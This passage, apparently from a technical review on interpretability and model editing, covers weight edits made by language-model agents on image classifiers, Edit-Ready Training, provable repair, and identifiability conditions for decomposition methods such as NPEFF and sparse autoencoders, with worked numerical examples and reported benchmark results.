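The language model has no access to the images. It can request the network's predictions and margins on them, average activations, and the contribution of each activation to a margin. It may make 20 such requests, read weights 30 times and change them 8 times. One change can cover up to 65,536 weights, enough to rewrite the whole final layer. One reading returns at most 512 values, which prevents the language model from copying the network and retraining it elsewhere. The language model gets no gradients, cannot train the network or add layers,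 and has no information about how the network was trained.

The score is again success minus side effect on unseen images. For requests to move a concept, success is the fraction of the concept's images that move to the new class, and the side effect is the fraction of other images whose prediction changes. The main experiment covers nine combinations of dataset, request and network. On networks with standard training, Astra's mean score was 0.63 and Opus's was 0.60. The open-weight models attempted eight of the nine combinations, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.67, GLM-5.3-Flash 0.50 and Gemma-4-26B 0.31. Gemma left the weights unchanged in more than half of its attempts.

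Astra and Opus got most of their final score from their first change, which also lowered test accuracy by roughly 5 to 10 points. Later changes recovered part of this loss, leaving a final drop of 3 to 4 points.

Nearly all the edits changed the final layer. Astra changed that layer's weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308. Only 18 of the 600 attempts changed earlier layers. Opus's edits were almost exactly rank one and typically affected only the old and new class and between 2% and 8% of the activations. Opus tended to choose the activations that differed most between support and reference images. Astra spread its changes more widely, over an average of 206 of the 512 activations in ResNet-18 and 638 of the 768 in ViT-B/16.

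### The update in numbers

Ropinski and Kranz describe Opus's typical edits with a formula:

W′ = W₀ + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ.

W₀ is the starting matrix, and the edit is meant to move images from class y to class t. The vector e_t has a 1 for class t and zeros elsewhere, and e_y is defined the same way for class y. The edit therefore adds βd to the weights of class t and subtracts it from those of class y. The direction d comes from the difference between the average activations of the support images, μ_S, and those of the reference images, μ_R. In the simpler of two rules, W₀ is the original matrix W, and d is 1 for the eight activations with the largest difference and 0 for the rest.

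The step size β is just large enough for the support images to prefer class t to class y by 1 on average:

β = (m + 1) / (2μ_Sᵀd),

where m is the average amount by which y's logit exceeds t's on these images. The formula also has limits that keep β between 0 and 10.

In the invented classifier, the dim zebra has an outline activation of 2 and a stripes activation of 1, and the horse logit exceeds the zebra logit by 0.5. If the reference images are horses with average activations (2, 0), the difference is (0, 1). With only two activations, let d select the one with the larger difference, which is stripes. The step size is (0.5 + 1) / (2 × 1) = 0.75. The zebra's weight on stripes rises from 0.5 to 1.25, and the horse's falls from −1 to −1.75.

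This corrects the zebra but mislabels the tiger, which was not among the reference images. If half the references are tigers with activations (1, 3), the reference average becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the difference becomes (0.5, −0.5). Now d selects the outline, and β is 1.5 / (2 × 2) = 0.375. The zebra's weight on outline rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the horse's falls from 1.5 to 1.125.

| Image | Margin before | After the edit with horse references | After the edit with horse and tiger references |
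|---|---|---|---|
| Dim zebra | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 0.5 | −1.75 | 0.13 |

The edit with both kinds of reference classifies all three correctly, though with small margins for the horse and the tiger. It works without identifying stripes as a component, and it leaves every weight on stripes unchanged. But the result depends on which images the engineer chooses as references, and a real classifier has many more classes where the edit could cause errors.

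The other rule sets d to the whole difference, scaled to length 1, and first removes every class's weight along d. With horse references, this also deletes the tiger's positive weight on stripes. The step size becomes 1.5, and the tiger's margin falls to −5.5.

### Training a network to be easier to edit

Edit-Ready Training (ERT) tries to prevent such side effects by shaping the activations during training. At each step, ERT picks some concepts and uses one of the two rules to calculate a temporary edit for each. It then tests whether each edit moves four more images of the concept to the new class and leaves predictions for images of other concepts unchanged. ERT adjusts the whole network to make both outcomes more likely, then discards the edits.

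In the invented classifier, this would favour separate activations for zebra stripes and tiger stripes. Suppose a third activation is 1 for the dim zebra and 0 for the tiger, and no class's logit depends on it yet. An edit along this activation alone, with the same step size of 0.75, corrects the zebra and leaves all the tiger's logits unchanged. ERT is meant to create during training the kind of separation that decomposition is used to find afterwards, but only someone who controls the training can use it.

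ERT raised the mean score from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus, on concepts not used in its training. Editable Neural Networks, an older method that trains with gradient-step edits instead, scored 0.71 for Astra and 0.68 for Opus. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Training with edits more like Opus's own brought no reliable further gain.

The effect on errors is more mixed than these averages suggest. The table gives Opus's results on the five combinations that involve correcting errors. The accuracy columns show the change in accuracy on the full test set, in percentage points.

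| Request and network | Success, standard | Success, ERT | Accuracy change, standard | Accuracy change, ERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 confusion, ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 0.64 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 confusion, ViT-B/16 | 0.62 | 0.74 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Entity-30 confusion, ResNet-50 | 0.45 | 0.77 | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| PACS sketches, ResNet-18 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −3.4 | −5.4 |
| PACS sketches, ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −4.1 | −6.6 |

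In every row, the edits on average broke more predictions than they corrected, because the target groups are small. ERT raised success in all five rows, but the average accuracy loss also grew, from 1.9 to 3.2 points. For sketches on ViT-B/16, the ERT network was also less accurate before the edits, at 85% compared with 90%.

### What constraint solving can guarantee

Provable repair calculates a change to a network's weights that makes it give the required outputs for a given list of inputs. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, PRDNN and APRNN, which turn the repair into a linear programming problem. Linear programming finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities, or shows that there is none.

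The final layer shows why this works. For a given image, its input activations are fixed, so each logit is a linear function of the weights, and "zebra must beat horse by at least 0.1" is a linear inequality. Suppose that an engineer allows only the zebra's two weights to change, and requires margins of at least 0.1 for the dim zebra and the tiger. If a and b are the changes to the zebra's weights on outline and stripes, the requirements are

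2a + b ≥ 0.6 for the zebra, and a + 3b ≤ 0.4 for the tiger.

The solution with the smallest total change is a = 0.3 and b = 0. The zebra's weight on outline rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives the dim zebra a margin of 0.1 and the tiger 0.2. Both results are certain without further testing.

A guarantee can also cover a region containing infinitely many inputs. If the region of activations is a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, checking the corners is enough, because a linear function is lowest at one of them. Suppose the requirement covers every image with an outline activation from 1.8 to 2.2 and a stripes activation from 0.9 to 1.1. The edit fails at the corner (2.2, 0.9), where the horse logit (2.4) exceeds the zebra logit (2.21), so the solver would have to find another edit. Regions of images are harder to check than regions of final-layer activations, because the earlier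 layers distort them. According to Sun and colleagues, methods with guarantees often work poorly on large networks and may work only with certain activation functions.

The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the list or region. Suppose a horse behind a striped fence has activations (3, 1.8). The original classifier labels it correctly with a margin of 0.3, but after the edit its zebra logit (3.3) exceeds its horse logit (2.7). If this horse is added to the list and the constants stay at zero, the only way to satisfy all the requirements is to make stripes count toward "horse" rather than "zebra". For example, the zebra's weights could become 2.05 for outline and −2 for stripes. The classifier would then label all three listed images correctly, but it would label an ordinary horse without stripes a zebra.

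The guarantee also covers only the edit's outputs, not whether the edit changed the component responsible for the mistake. Many weight changes can satisfy the same inequalities, and a solver picks one by a rule such as the smallest total change. Here the solver changed the weight on outline, even though the zebra's faint stripes explain the error.

Results reported by Sun and colleagues suggest that guaranteed repair can substantially reduce a network's accuracy on other inputs. They tested APRNN against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network predict a class chosen by an attacker, and against small image changes designed to cause errors. On ResNet-18, APRNN reduced the attacks' success by at least 96.7% in all four tests, but it also reduced accuracy by 5%, 32%, 28% and 34%. On VGG16, accuracy hardly changed, but the backdoor still worked on roughly 11% to 19% of triggered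 images not used in the repair.

Their own method, SHARPEN, gives no guarantee. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the faulty output, selects the neurons whose contributions look most abnormal, and searches for better weights for them by trial and error. On the same four ResNet-18 tests, it reduced the attacks' success by at least 99.8%, with accuracy changes between −0.4% and +7%. On one VGG16 backdoor, however, accuracy fell by 11%. The comparison with other methods needs some caution because one entry in the results would put another method's accuracy above 100%.

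The choice of neurons can also greatly affect SHARPEN's repairs. In a test on VGG13, repairing the selected neurons reduced a backdoor's success by 99%, while the same search on random neurons reduced it by only 0.5%. SHARPEN selects from the network's existing neurons, so it did not have to recover components first. For backdoors, however, it selected them by comparing the faulty network with a clean version from before the attack, and an owner who still has that version could use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

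## What theory guarantees about the recovered components

Provable repair guarantees the outputs of an edited network on listed inputs, whichever parts the edit changes. An engineer who edits along a component needs a different assurance, that the component is a real part of the network and stands for the intended concept. This takes four guarantees:

1. The search finds the best fit, meaning the components with the smallest error by the method's own measure.
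2. The best fit is unique, apart from harmless differences such as the order and scale of the components. Statisticians call this property identifiability.
3. The unique fit matches the parts that the network really uses.
4. One of the components matches the concept that the user has chosen.

None of these properties implies the next. SITH's singular value decomposition has the first two, because standard software computes it reliably and its terms are unique if no two singular values are equal. But it lacks the third in the invented classifier, because each term mixes outline with stripes.

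In the table, "no" means that the method lacks this guarantee, although it may still succeed in practice. The last row refers to the direction along which a set of activations varies most.

| Method | Finds the best fit | Best fit is unique | Matches the network's parts | Matches the chosen concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (SITH) | Yes | Yes, if the singular values differ | No | No |
| NPEFF, low-rank | No | For exact fits that meet Kruskal's condition | No | No |
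| NPEFF, diagonal; CRAFT | No | For exact fits, under separate conditions | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | For exact, sparse fits that meet the spark condition | No | No |
| First principal component of examples of a concept | Yes | Yes, if one direction varies most | No | Under assumptions about the examples |

The fourth column contains only "no" because uniqueness theorems assume that the network or its activations have the structure the method is designed to find. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network has that structure.

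### What Matena and Raffel claim for NPEFF

In 2023, Matena and Raffel claimed something close to the third guarantee, writing that their experiments verify that the links between parameter directions and examples "actually reflect the model's processing". In the 2026 revision, they count any part of the network as a processing strategy if it matters for how the network handles some group of examples, and they argue that their components meet this definition. They do not claim to have proved which algorithms the network runs.

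These claims rest on experiments. The revision's theory covers a narrower point, that compressing the gradients should leave the coefficients nearly unchanged.

### When many decompositions fit equally well

Suppose that a network has two parameters and that the PEF of every example is a multiple of the identity matrix, which has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The prediction is then equally sensitive to changes in every direction. NPEFF has to write the identity as a sum of two matrices of the form ggᵀ, and it can do this in many ways:

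| Two directions | First matrix | Second matrix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) | (0.64, 0.48), (0.48, 0.36) | (0.36, −0.48), (−0.48, 0.64) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

Any two perpendicular directions of length 1 work equally well. If the first parameter processes outlines and the second processes stripes, one run might return outlines and stripes separately, and another might return two mixtures of them. Both runs fit with zero error, and more examples of the same kind would not help choose between them. The definition of a processing strategy does not help either, because every direction is equally important for these examples.

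A three-class classifier produces such a matrix when it gives each class a probability of one third and the gradients for the three classes have equal length and lie 120 degrees apart.

A single example of a different kind can identify the components. Suppose its PEF has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce both this matrix and the identity. Their coefficients are equal in the old examples but have a ratio of 3 to 1 in the new one, and this change distinguishes the two components.

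### Kruskal's condition

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal published a general condition for uniqueness in 1977. It applies to three-way arrays, which are blocks of numbers with three indices. Stacking the PEFs of many examples gives such a block, indexed by example, row and column. The low-rank version of NPEFF approximates the entry for example i, row a and column b as

Σ Wᵢⱼ · Hⱼₐ · Hⱼᵦ, summed over the components j,

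where row j of H is the pseudo-Fisher vector of component j. The three factors are therefore W, H and H again. Matena and Raffel note that this is a tensor decomposition, a variant of an older method called INDSCAL, but they do not apply Kruskal's theorem to it.

The application is short. A set of lists of numbers is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let k_W be the largest number such that every choice of that many columns of W is linearly independent, and let k_H be the same for the pseudo-Fisher vectors. By Kruskal's theorem, an exact decomposition into C components is unique, up to order and scale, if

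k_W + k_H + k_H ≥ 2C + 2.

If all C pseudo-Fisher vectors are linearly independent, k_H equals C and the condition reduces to k_W ≥ 2, which means that every component has at least one nonzero coefficient and no two columns of coefficients are proportional. The table applies the condition to the earlier two-parameter case with examples A, B and C, to the identity case, and to two of Matena and Raffel's decompositions of the film review task, SST2.

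| Case | C | k_W | k_H | Sum | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Identity matrices | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| SST2, gradients compressed to 1,024 numbers | 512 | at most 512 | at most 512 | at most 1,536 | 1,026 |
| SST2, gradients compressed to 128 numbers | 512 | at most 512 | at most 128 | at most 768 | 1,026 |

The first case meets the condition, so its two components are the only exact answer. The last case cannot meet it, because lists of 128 numbers allow at most 128 independent directions. Failing the condition does not prove that several answers exist, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But heavy compression can remove the guarantee while the components look almost as good as before.

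Uniqueness also holds only among decompositions with the same number of components, which the user chooses. With one component too many, an exact fit can include two copies of the same component, with its coefficients split between them in any proportion. The sign of each pseudo-Fisher vector is also undetermined, so even a unique component does not show in which direction to change the parameters.

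Component set expansion makes the condition harder to meet. Even if the frozen directions are correct, the new components need coefficients whose ratios vary across the chosen examples. Picking very similar examples, such as zebras that all stand in dry grass, reduces that variation.

### Why NPEFF's real fits fall outside the theorem

Kruskal's theorem requires an exact fit, which would defeat much of NPEFF's purpose. With two classes, each PEF is a positive number times vvᵀ, where v is the gradient of the margin. A sum of ggᵀ terms with positive coefficients never has this form if it includes two or more independent directions g. An exact fit with independent directions would therefore give each example exactly one component. Gradient clustering imposes this restriction from the start, and Matena and Raffel designed NPEFF to avoid it.

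The limit rises with the number of classes. An exact fit can use as many independent components for an example as the rank of its PEF, which is at most the number of classes minus one. The limit is therefore two components for the three-class sentence model and nine for the ten topics of YAT. For the 151 intentions of CLINC150, Matena and Raffel reduce the rank to four to save memory, so the limit is four.

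The invented classifier shows why a few components can't fit exactly. If only the zebra class's two weights may change, each photograph's PEF points in the same direction as its activations. That direction is (2, 1) for the dim zebra, (1, 3) for the tiger and (3, 1.8) for the horse behind the fence. No two of these are proportional, so an exact fit needs a component for each photograph.

The measured errors are accordingly large. The scaled PEFs have norm 1, so setting all coefficients to zero would give a squared error of 1 per example. Matena and Raffel report that increasing the number of components from 32 to 2,048 reduces the error from 0.53 to 0.32 on SST2 and from 0.63 to 0.32 on CLINC150. With 2,048 components, the errors on held-out examples are slightly higher, at 0.36 on SST2 and 0.39 on CLINC150.

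A factorization can fit the PEFs closely and still have the wrong components. Suppose half the examples have a PEF with 1.05 and 0.95 on the diagonal, and the other half have 0.95 and 1.05. The coefficient columns are not proportional, so the exact fit is unique, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are wrong by 45 degrees, can still produce the identity matrix. Using that matrix to approximate each PEF leaves an error of only 0.25% of the squared norm. NPEFF's actual errors are more than 100 times as large.

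The non-negative coefficients ensure that a best approximate fit exists, because they prevent NPEFF's components from cancelling each other. In tensor decompositions that allow negative terms, two components can grow without limit while almost cancelling, and the error may approach a minimum without reaching it.

The updates may not find that best fit. Because the error never rises, it must settle at some value, but that value may not be the lowest possible. For instance, if two components start with the same direction and the same coefficients, every update changes both equally, so they always act as a single component. For examples A and B, whose directions are perpendicular, the best single component leaves a total squared error of 1, whereas two different components would leave none. Random starting values make such an exact tie practically impossible, but they do not rule out other poor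 stopping points.

Getting close to the final error is not enough to recover the components either. With the early stop on CLINC150, Matena and Raffel lost more than half of their label-tuned components, even though the error was less than 7% above that of the full run.

### The diagonal version needs different conditions

The diagonal version describes each component by a list of non-negative sensitivities, which usually gives a matrix of rank above one. Kruskal's theorem does not apply because the method factors a two-way table of examples and parameters into only two matrices, W and H. For any invertible matrix M, (WM)(M⁻¹H) = WH, so only the requirement that W and H be non-negative can make the factorization unique.

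The ban is not always sufficient. Suppose that one photograph has sensitivities of 2 and 1 to two parameters, and another has 1 and 2. Both of these decompositions are exact:

| Components | Coefficients, first photograph | Coefficients, second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The decomposition is unique if every component has at least one example that uses no other component, and at least one parameter that no other component affects. The examples ensure that WM can be non-negative only if M is, and the parameters likewise require M⁻¹ to be non-negative. A non-negative matrix whose inverse is also non-negative can only reorder and rescale the components. In the case above, adding photographs with sensitivities (1, 0) and (0, 1) would leave only the first decomposition, because the second would need negative coefficients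 to reproduce them.

Weaker conditions can also suffice, but they all require enough examples in which some components are absent. For ResNet-50, the strong condition would require, for each of the 512 components, a photograph that uses only that component. CRAFT has the same problem because it also factors a non-negative table. Even a unique factorization would not restore what the diagonal version discards, such as the difference between examples A and B.

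### The spark condition for dictionaries

Whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is unique depends on its spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) adapts a classic result about such dictionaries to show that if every input uses at most s directions and the spark exceeds 2s, the distribution of the activations determines the dictionary and the strengths, up to order and scale.

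Part of the reason is that if two different sets of strengths, each using at most s directions, gave the same activations, their difference would be a combination of at most 2s directions that equals zero. A spark above 2s rules this out. The earlier dictionary with outline, stripes and zebra pattern has a spark of 3, because any two of its directions are independent but all three are not. The condition holds with one direction per photograph, since 3 is greater than 2. It fails with two, since the spark would have to exceed 4, and the dim zebra did have two exact descriptions.

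In a layer with 768 activations, the spark is at most 769, so the theorem can cover up to 384 directions per input. For an autoencoder that uses 32 directions per input, the theorem requires every set of 64 directions to be linearly independent. That is plausible for a large layer, but nobody could check every set, because a dictionary of 65,536 directions has more than 10²⁰⁰ of them.

The theorem also assumes that the data is varied enough for every set of s directions to occur together, with strengths of any size and either sign. If stripes never appear without dry grass, this assumption fails. Most autoencoders produce only non-negative strengths, so they don't match this version of the theorem.

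The spark result is a special case of a more general theorem in the same paper. Suppose two models of how concepts produce activations fit the same data. Under certain conditions, some function must convert one model's concept strengths into the other's. That function must be consistent with the method's assumptions about how the strengths are distributed and how they combine into activations. If only reordering and rescaling are consistent with both sets of assumptions, the data identify the concepts.

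Squires and Ravikumar also apply the theorem to independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent concepts. If the concepts combine linearly, any invertible linear map might turn one answer into another. Requiring the concepts to be independent with equal variance leaves only rotations and reflections. If all the concepts' strengths follow a normal distribution, every rotation remains possible, because the data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The identity matrices caused the same problem for NPEFF. If at most one concept's strength follows a normal distribution, only harmless changes remain.

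Squires and Ravikumar acknowledge that ordinary sparse autoencoders lack the corresponding guarantee, because their standard design does not enforce the spark condition. Training also finds only an approximate fit through a non-convex search, whereas the theorem assumes exact knowledge of the activations' distribution, as if from unlimited data. If two runs return different dictionaries, the same request, such as "raise stripes", will change the activations in different ways.

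Even a dictionary that meets every condition only describes how the activations arise. Later layers may not use some of its directions. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top of that scale require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

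### Directions for a chosen concept

The fourth guarantee is easier to obtain if the user supplies examples of the concept. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAFE-Dict* for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A language model writes sentences for each concept, such as "bowl" or "gasoline". The researchers run each sentence and an image through the robot's model and record the activations in the last decoder layer. They use the first principal component of these activations, the direction of greatest variation, as the concept's direction. They claim that such directions are identifiable under standard assumptions of sparse dictionary learning.

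The guarantee takes the form of a bound on the angle between the estimated direction and the true one. For n examples and d activations, the error is of order √(log d / n) under three assumptions:

- Concept-selective sampling: the examples differ in the target concept, and nothing else varies along with it.
- Bounded noise: everything else that affects the activations has a limited effect on each example.
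- A spectral gap: the activations vary more along the concept's direction than along any other, by a clear margin.

With 4,096 activations, √(log d / n) is 0.83 for 12 examples, 0.29 for 100 and 0.09 for 1,000. The bound multiplies these values by a constant that depends on the noise and the gap, so they show the trend but not the angle itself. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound, while doubling the layer's width raises it by only about 4%.

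The first assumption is hard to reconcile with sentences that all contain the concept. Suppose that every sentence about bowls has a bowl strength of 2 and, because all the sentences are instructions, a style strength of 3. A third direction, which separates carrying from placing, has a strength of 1 in half the sentences and −1 in the other half. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which removes the constant bowl and style strengths and leaves carrying as the direction of greatest variation. Without the subtraction, the first component is a mixture of bowl and style, 56 degrees from the bowl direction. More sentences of the same kind would not fix either error. Subtracting the average of otherwise similar instructions without a bowl from the average of the bowl sentences would give the right direction.

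The printed examples raise a second doubt. Wen and colleagues intend each sentence to contain a single target concept, but nearly all the gasoline sentences they show also mention a can, container or tank. The resulting direction could represent gasoline, containers or both. Their experiments show that weakening the directions of harmful concepts reduces unsafe behaviour, but weakening a mixed direction could have the same effect.

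### Do a user's examples meet the assumptions?

Someone who wants a direction for stripes can check each assumption on a set of photographs with and without them.

| Assumption | How photographs can violate it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-selective sampling | All the striped animals stand in dry grass | Whether grass, brightness and type of animal are equally common with and without stripes |
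| Bounded noise | A few photographs have extreme activations | Whether the direction shifts when one leaves out a single photograph |
| Spectral gap | Brightness varies more than stripes do | Whether the largest variance is clearly above the second largest |

If stripes and grass always appear together and affect the activations equally, the first component lies halfway between them, 45 degrees from stripes, however many photographs the user collects. The bound on the angle is inversely proportional to the gap, and a gap of 0.1 requires 25 times as many examples as a gap of 0.5 for the same bound. The examples also have to be independent, so a hundred frames from one video may help little more than a single photograph.

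Misclassified images are the natural starting point for a repair, but they violate selective sampling almost by construction. The invented classifier labels a zebra a horse only if its outline activation is more than 1.5 times its stripes activation. A set of these errors therefore never includes a zebra with strong stripes and a weak outline, so the two properties are linked in the sample even if they are unrelated among zebras in general. Adding correctly classified zebras, other striped animals and plain horses would supply some of the missing combinations.

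## Tests of recovery where the right answer is known

Uniqueness theorems rely on conditions that a trained network may not meet. Researchers can measure recovery directly only when they already know the correct answer, usually because they created the network or the data themselves. Braun and colleagues used toy networks, and Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions.

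### NPEFF on a network compiled from a program

Matena and Raffel tested NPEFF on a network whose algorithm they had written. They used TRACR, a tool that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. Their program solves a much simplified version of the sentence-pair task. Each example contains two statements of the form "all cows eat grass", with "all" or "some", a subject and an object. The verb never changes, and the subjects and objects come from a hierarchy of 23 kinds of building. The program answers "entails" if one of three rules applies, and "neutral" otherwise. (Here everything counts as a kind of itself.)

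| First statement | Second statement | Condition on subjects | Condition on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Second is a kind of the first | First is a kind of the second |
| Some | Some | First is a kind of the second | First is a kind of the second |
| All | Some | Second is a kind of the first | First is a kind of the second |

The paper gives "All cows eat grass. Some bovines eat plants" as an example of entailment, but the printed program would return "neutral" because bovines are not a kind of cow. This does not affect the test, since the network follows the program even where the program's logic is incomplete.

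The compiled network has 23 layers and 23.5 million parameters. Matena and Raffel ran the low-rank version of NPEFF on 1,616 examples, once with 32 components and once with 128. They counted a component as a match if all of its top 128 examples shared a property that reflects a step of the program, such as the first statement starting with "all". In the first run, 30 of the 32 components matched, and in the second, 92 of the 128 did. The table groups the properties, and a component can count in more than one row.

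| Property shared by the top examples | 32 components | 128 components |
|---|---|---|
| First object is a particular building | 20 | 30 |
| Second object is a particular building | 5 | 34 |
| An object is a kind of a particular building, or the reverse | 2 | 6 |
| First object is the same as the second or a kind of it | 1 | 12 |
| One statement's "all" or "some" | 0 | 25 |
| Both statements' "all" or "some" | 4 | 15 |
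| The two subjects are the same | 0 | 1 |

Chance cannot explain these matches, because 128 random examples would almost never all share a property that only half of all examples have. But the count measures how many components correspond to a step, so it can be high even when some steps have no matching component. All three rules compare the subjects, yet only one component in either run matched a property of the subjects. Other components may represent the subjects in combinations that the search did not cover.

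Many components must also be near-duplicates. Each example has only one first object, so at most 12 buildings can be the first object in 128 or more of the 1,616 examples. The 20 components that each correspond to a particular first object therefore cover at most 12 buildings. These components are also the easiest to find, since any method that grouped examples by their words would produce them. Matena and Raffel report no comparison with another method on this network.

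Matena and Raffel also test only half of what they claim for NPEFF. They compare the components' top examples with the program, but they do not report checking whether a component's pseudo-Fisher vector points to the weights that carry out the corresponding step. This check is possible because those weights can be identified in a compiled network, and it would matter most to someone who wants to edit the network.

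They also caution that trained networks may work differently from compiled ones. TRACR gives each variable of the program its own place in the activations, whereas trained networks seem to let many features overlap. The steps of a compiled network should therefore be easier to separate. Success on this test is limited evidence of how well NPEFF performs on BERT, although a failure would have counted heavily against the method.

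### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, took the opposite approach. They controlled the data and left the network as its developers had trained it. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and recorded four concepts for each: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. These concepts have 11 values in total, such as "past" or "science". They could also make positive sentiment and science occur together as often as they liked by repeating some sentences.

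They trained several designs of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then estimated how important each direction i is for predicting each concept j. If R stands for these importances, written as shares that add up to 1, the two main measures are

disentanglement of direction i = 1 + Σ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ, summed over the concepts j,

completeness of concept j = 1 + Σ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ, summed over the directions i,

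with the logarithm scaled so that both run from 0 to 1. A direction that helps to predict only "striped" has a disentanglement of 1. If it is equally useful for every concept, its disentanglement is 0. If an autoencoder has four directions and two of them share "striped" equally, the completeness of "striped" is 0.5.

Disentanglement was high for every SAE design, meaning that a typical direction responded to one concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many directions, and the best prediction of a concept generally required about 10 of them. An engineer who changes only the best direction for stripes may therefore leave much of the network's information about stripes unchanged.

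For concepts that the user can label, simple classifiers trained on the activations were more accurate than the SAEs until the correlation between positive sentiment and science reached about 0.9, although the classifiers were already getting worse above 0.5. The SSAE, an unusual design that learns from the differences between pairs of sentences in which some concepts change, kept its accuracy even when positive sentiment and science always occurred together.

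Mueller and colleagues then tested the effect of each concept value's most correlated direction by setting its strength to five times the maximum seen in training. They measured the effect with classifiers on the model's last layer. Selectivity is the size of the change in the target value, divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. Those concepts have seven to nine values in total, so a direction that affected every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The table gives average selectivity at a low and a high correlation between positive sentiment and science.

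| SAE design | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (penalty on the strengths) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Even at a selectivity of 0.84, the unwanted changes add up to more than the intended one. They are spread over about eight values, so each is on average roughly 15% as large as the intended change. At 0.25, each is about half as large. Some individual directions did much better, with selectivity of up to 1.29, so clean control of a concept is possible in some cases.

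High disentanglement therefore did not predict selective control, because disentanglement measures what a direction responds to rather than the effect of changing it. Arad and colleagues found that the SAE directions that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues suggest that their own result may extend this finding. A concept's encoding and decoding directions can also differ, for a separate reason.

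When Mueller and colleagues changed two directions at once, the effect on the target was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case they report. The side effects therefore did not come from interactions between directions, and an engineer could measure those of each change separately and add them up. But this also means a component can work independently of all the others and still alter several concepts. The experiment covers only four concepts in sentences from a simple grammar.

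### Photographs that differ in one attribute

For image models, people's labels can serve as the known answer. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used 312 labelled attributes of birds, such as belly pattern, and 80 types of object in everyday scenes. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 directions on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

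Klotz and colleagues scored the match between a direction and an attribute by F1, which combines two fractions. If a direction is active in 40 photographs, 30 of which show stripes, and the whole set contains 50 photographs of striped animals, then 75% of the photographs where it is active show stripes, and it is active in 60% of those that show stripes. F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67. Combinations of up to three directions consistently matched the attributes better than single directions, which fits the low completeness that Mueller and colleagues found. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 directions, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five.

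A direction can match "striped" well because it responds to something that often appears with stripes. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, such as a bird's belly from solid to striped, and keep everything else the same. They made 2,933 such pairs for birds and 2,534 in which they removed an object from a scene. Their TAPAScore is the sum of two numbers: how much more often the directions for the new attribute switch on than off, and how much more often those for the old attribute switch off than on.

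They also ran every measure on an untrained SAE and on random activations. In both cases the TAPAScore fell to nearly zero, as it should, and the match scores clearly dropped. One existing measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, so it cannot show that training has found anything.

A good match did not guarantee the right response to a changed photograph. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 directions, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all SAEs on the everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for combinations of directions and negative for single directions. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

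Some of their edited photographs are flawed. When they rechecked 150 bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter, they rejected 10.7%. The test is also limited to changing the image and observing the components. Repair requires changing a component and observing the prediction, which they leave to future work.

### Do two training runs find the same components?

Without a known answer, researchers can still compare two runs of the same method. If there is one correct set of components and the runs return different sets, at least one run has failed to recover it exactly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They matched each direction in one SAE with a direction in the other to maximize the average similarity. A pair counted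 as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder weights, and both sets of weights gave the same pairing.

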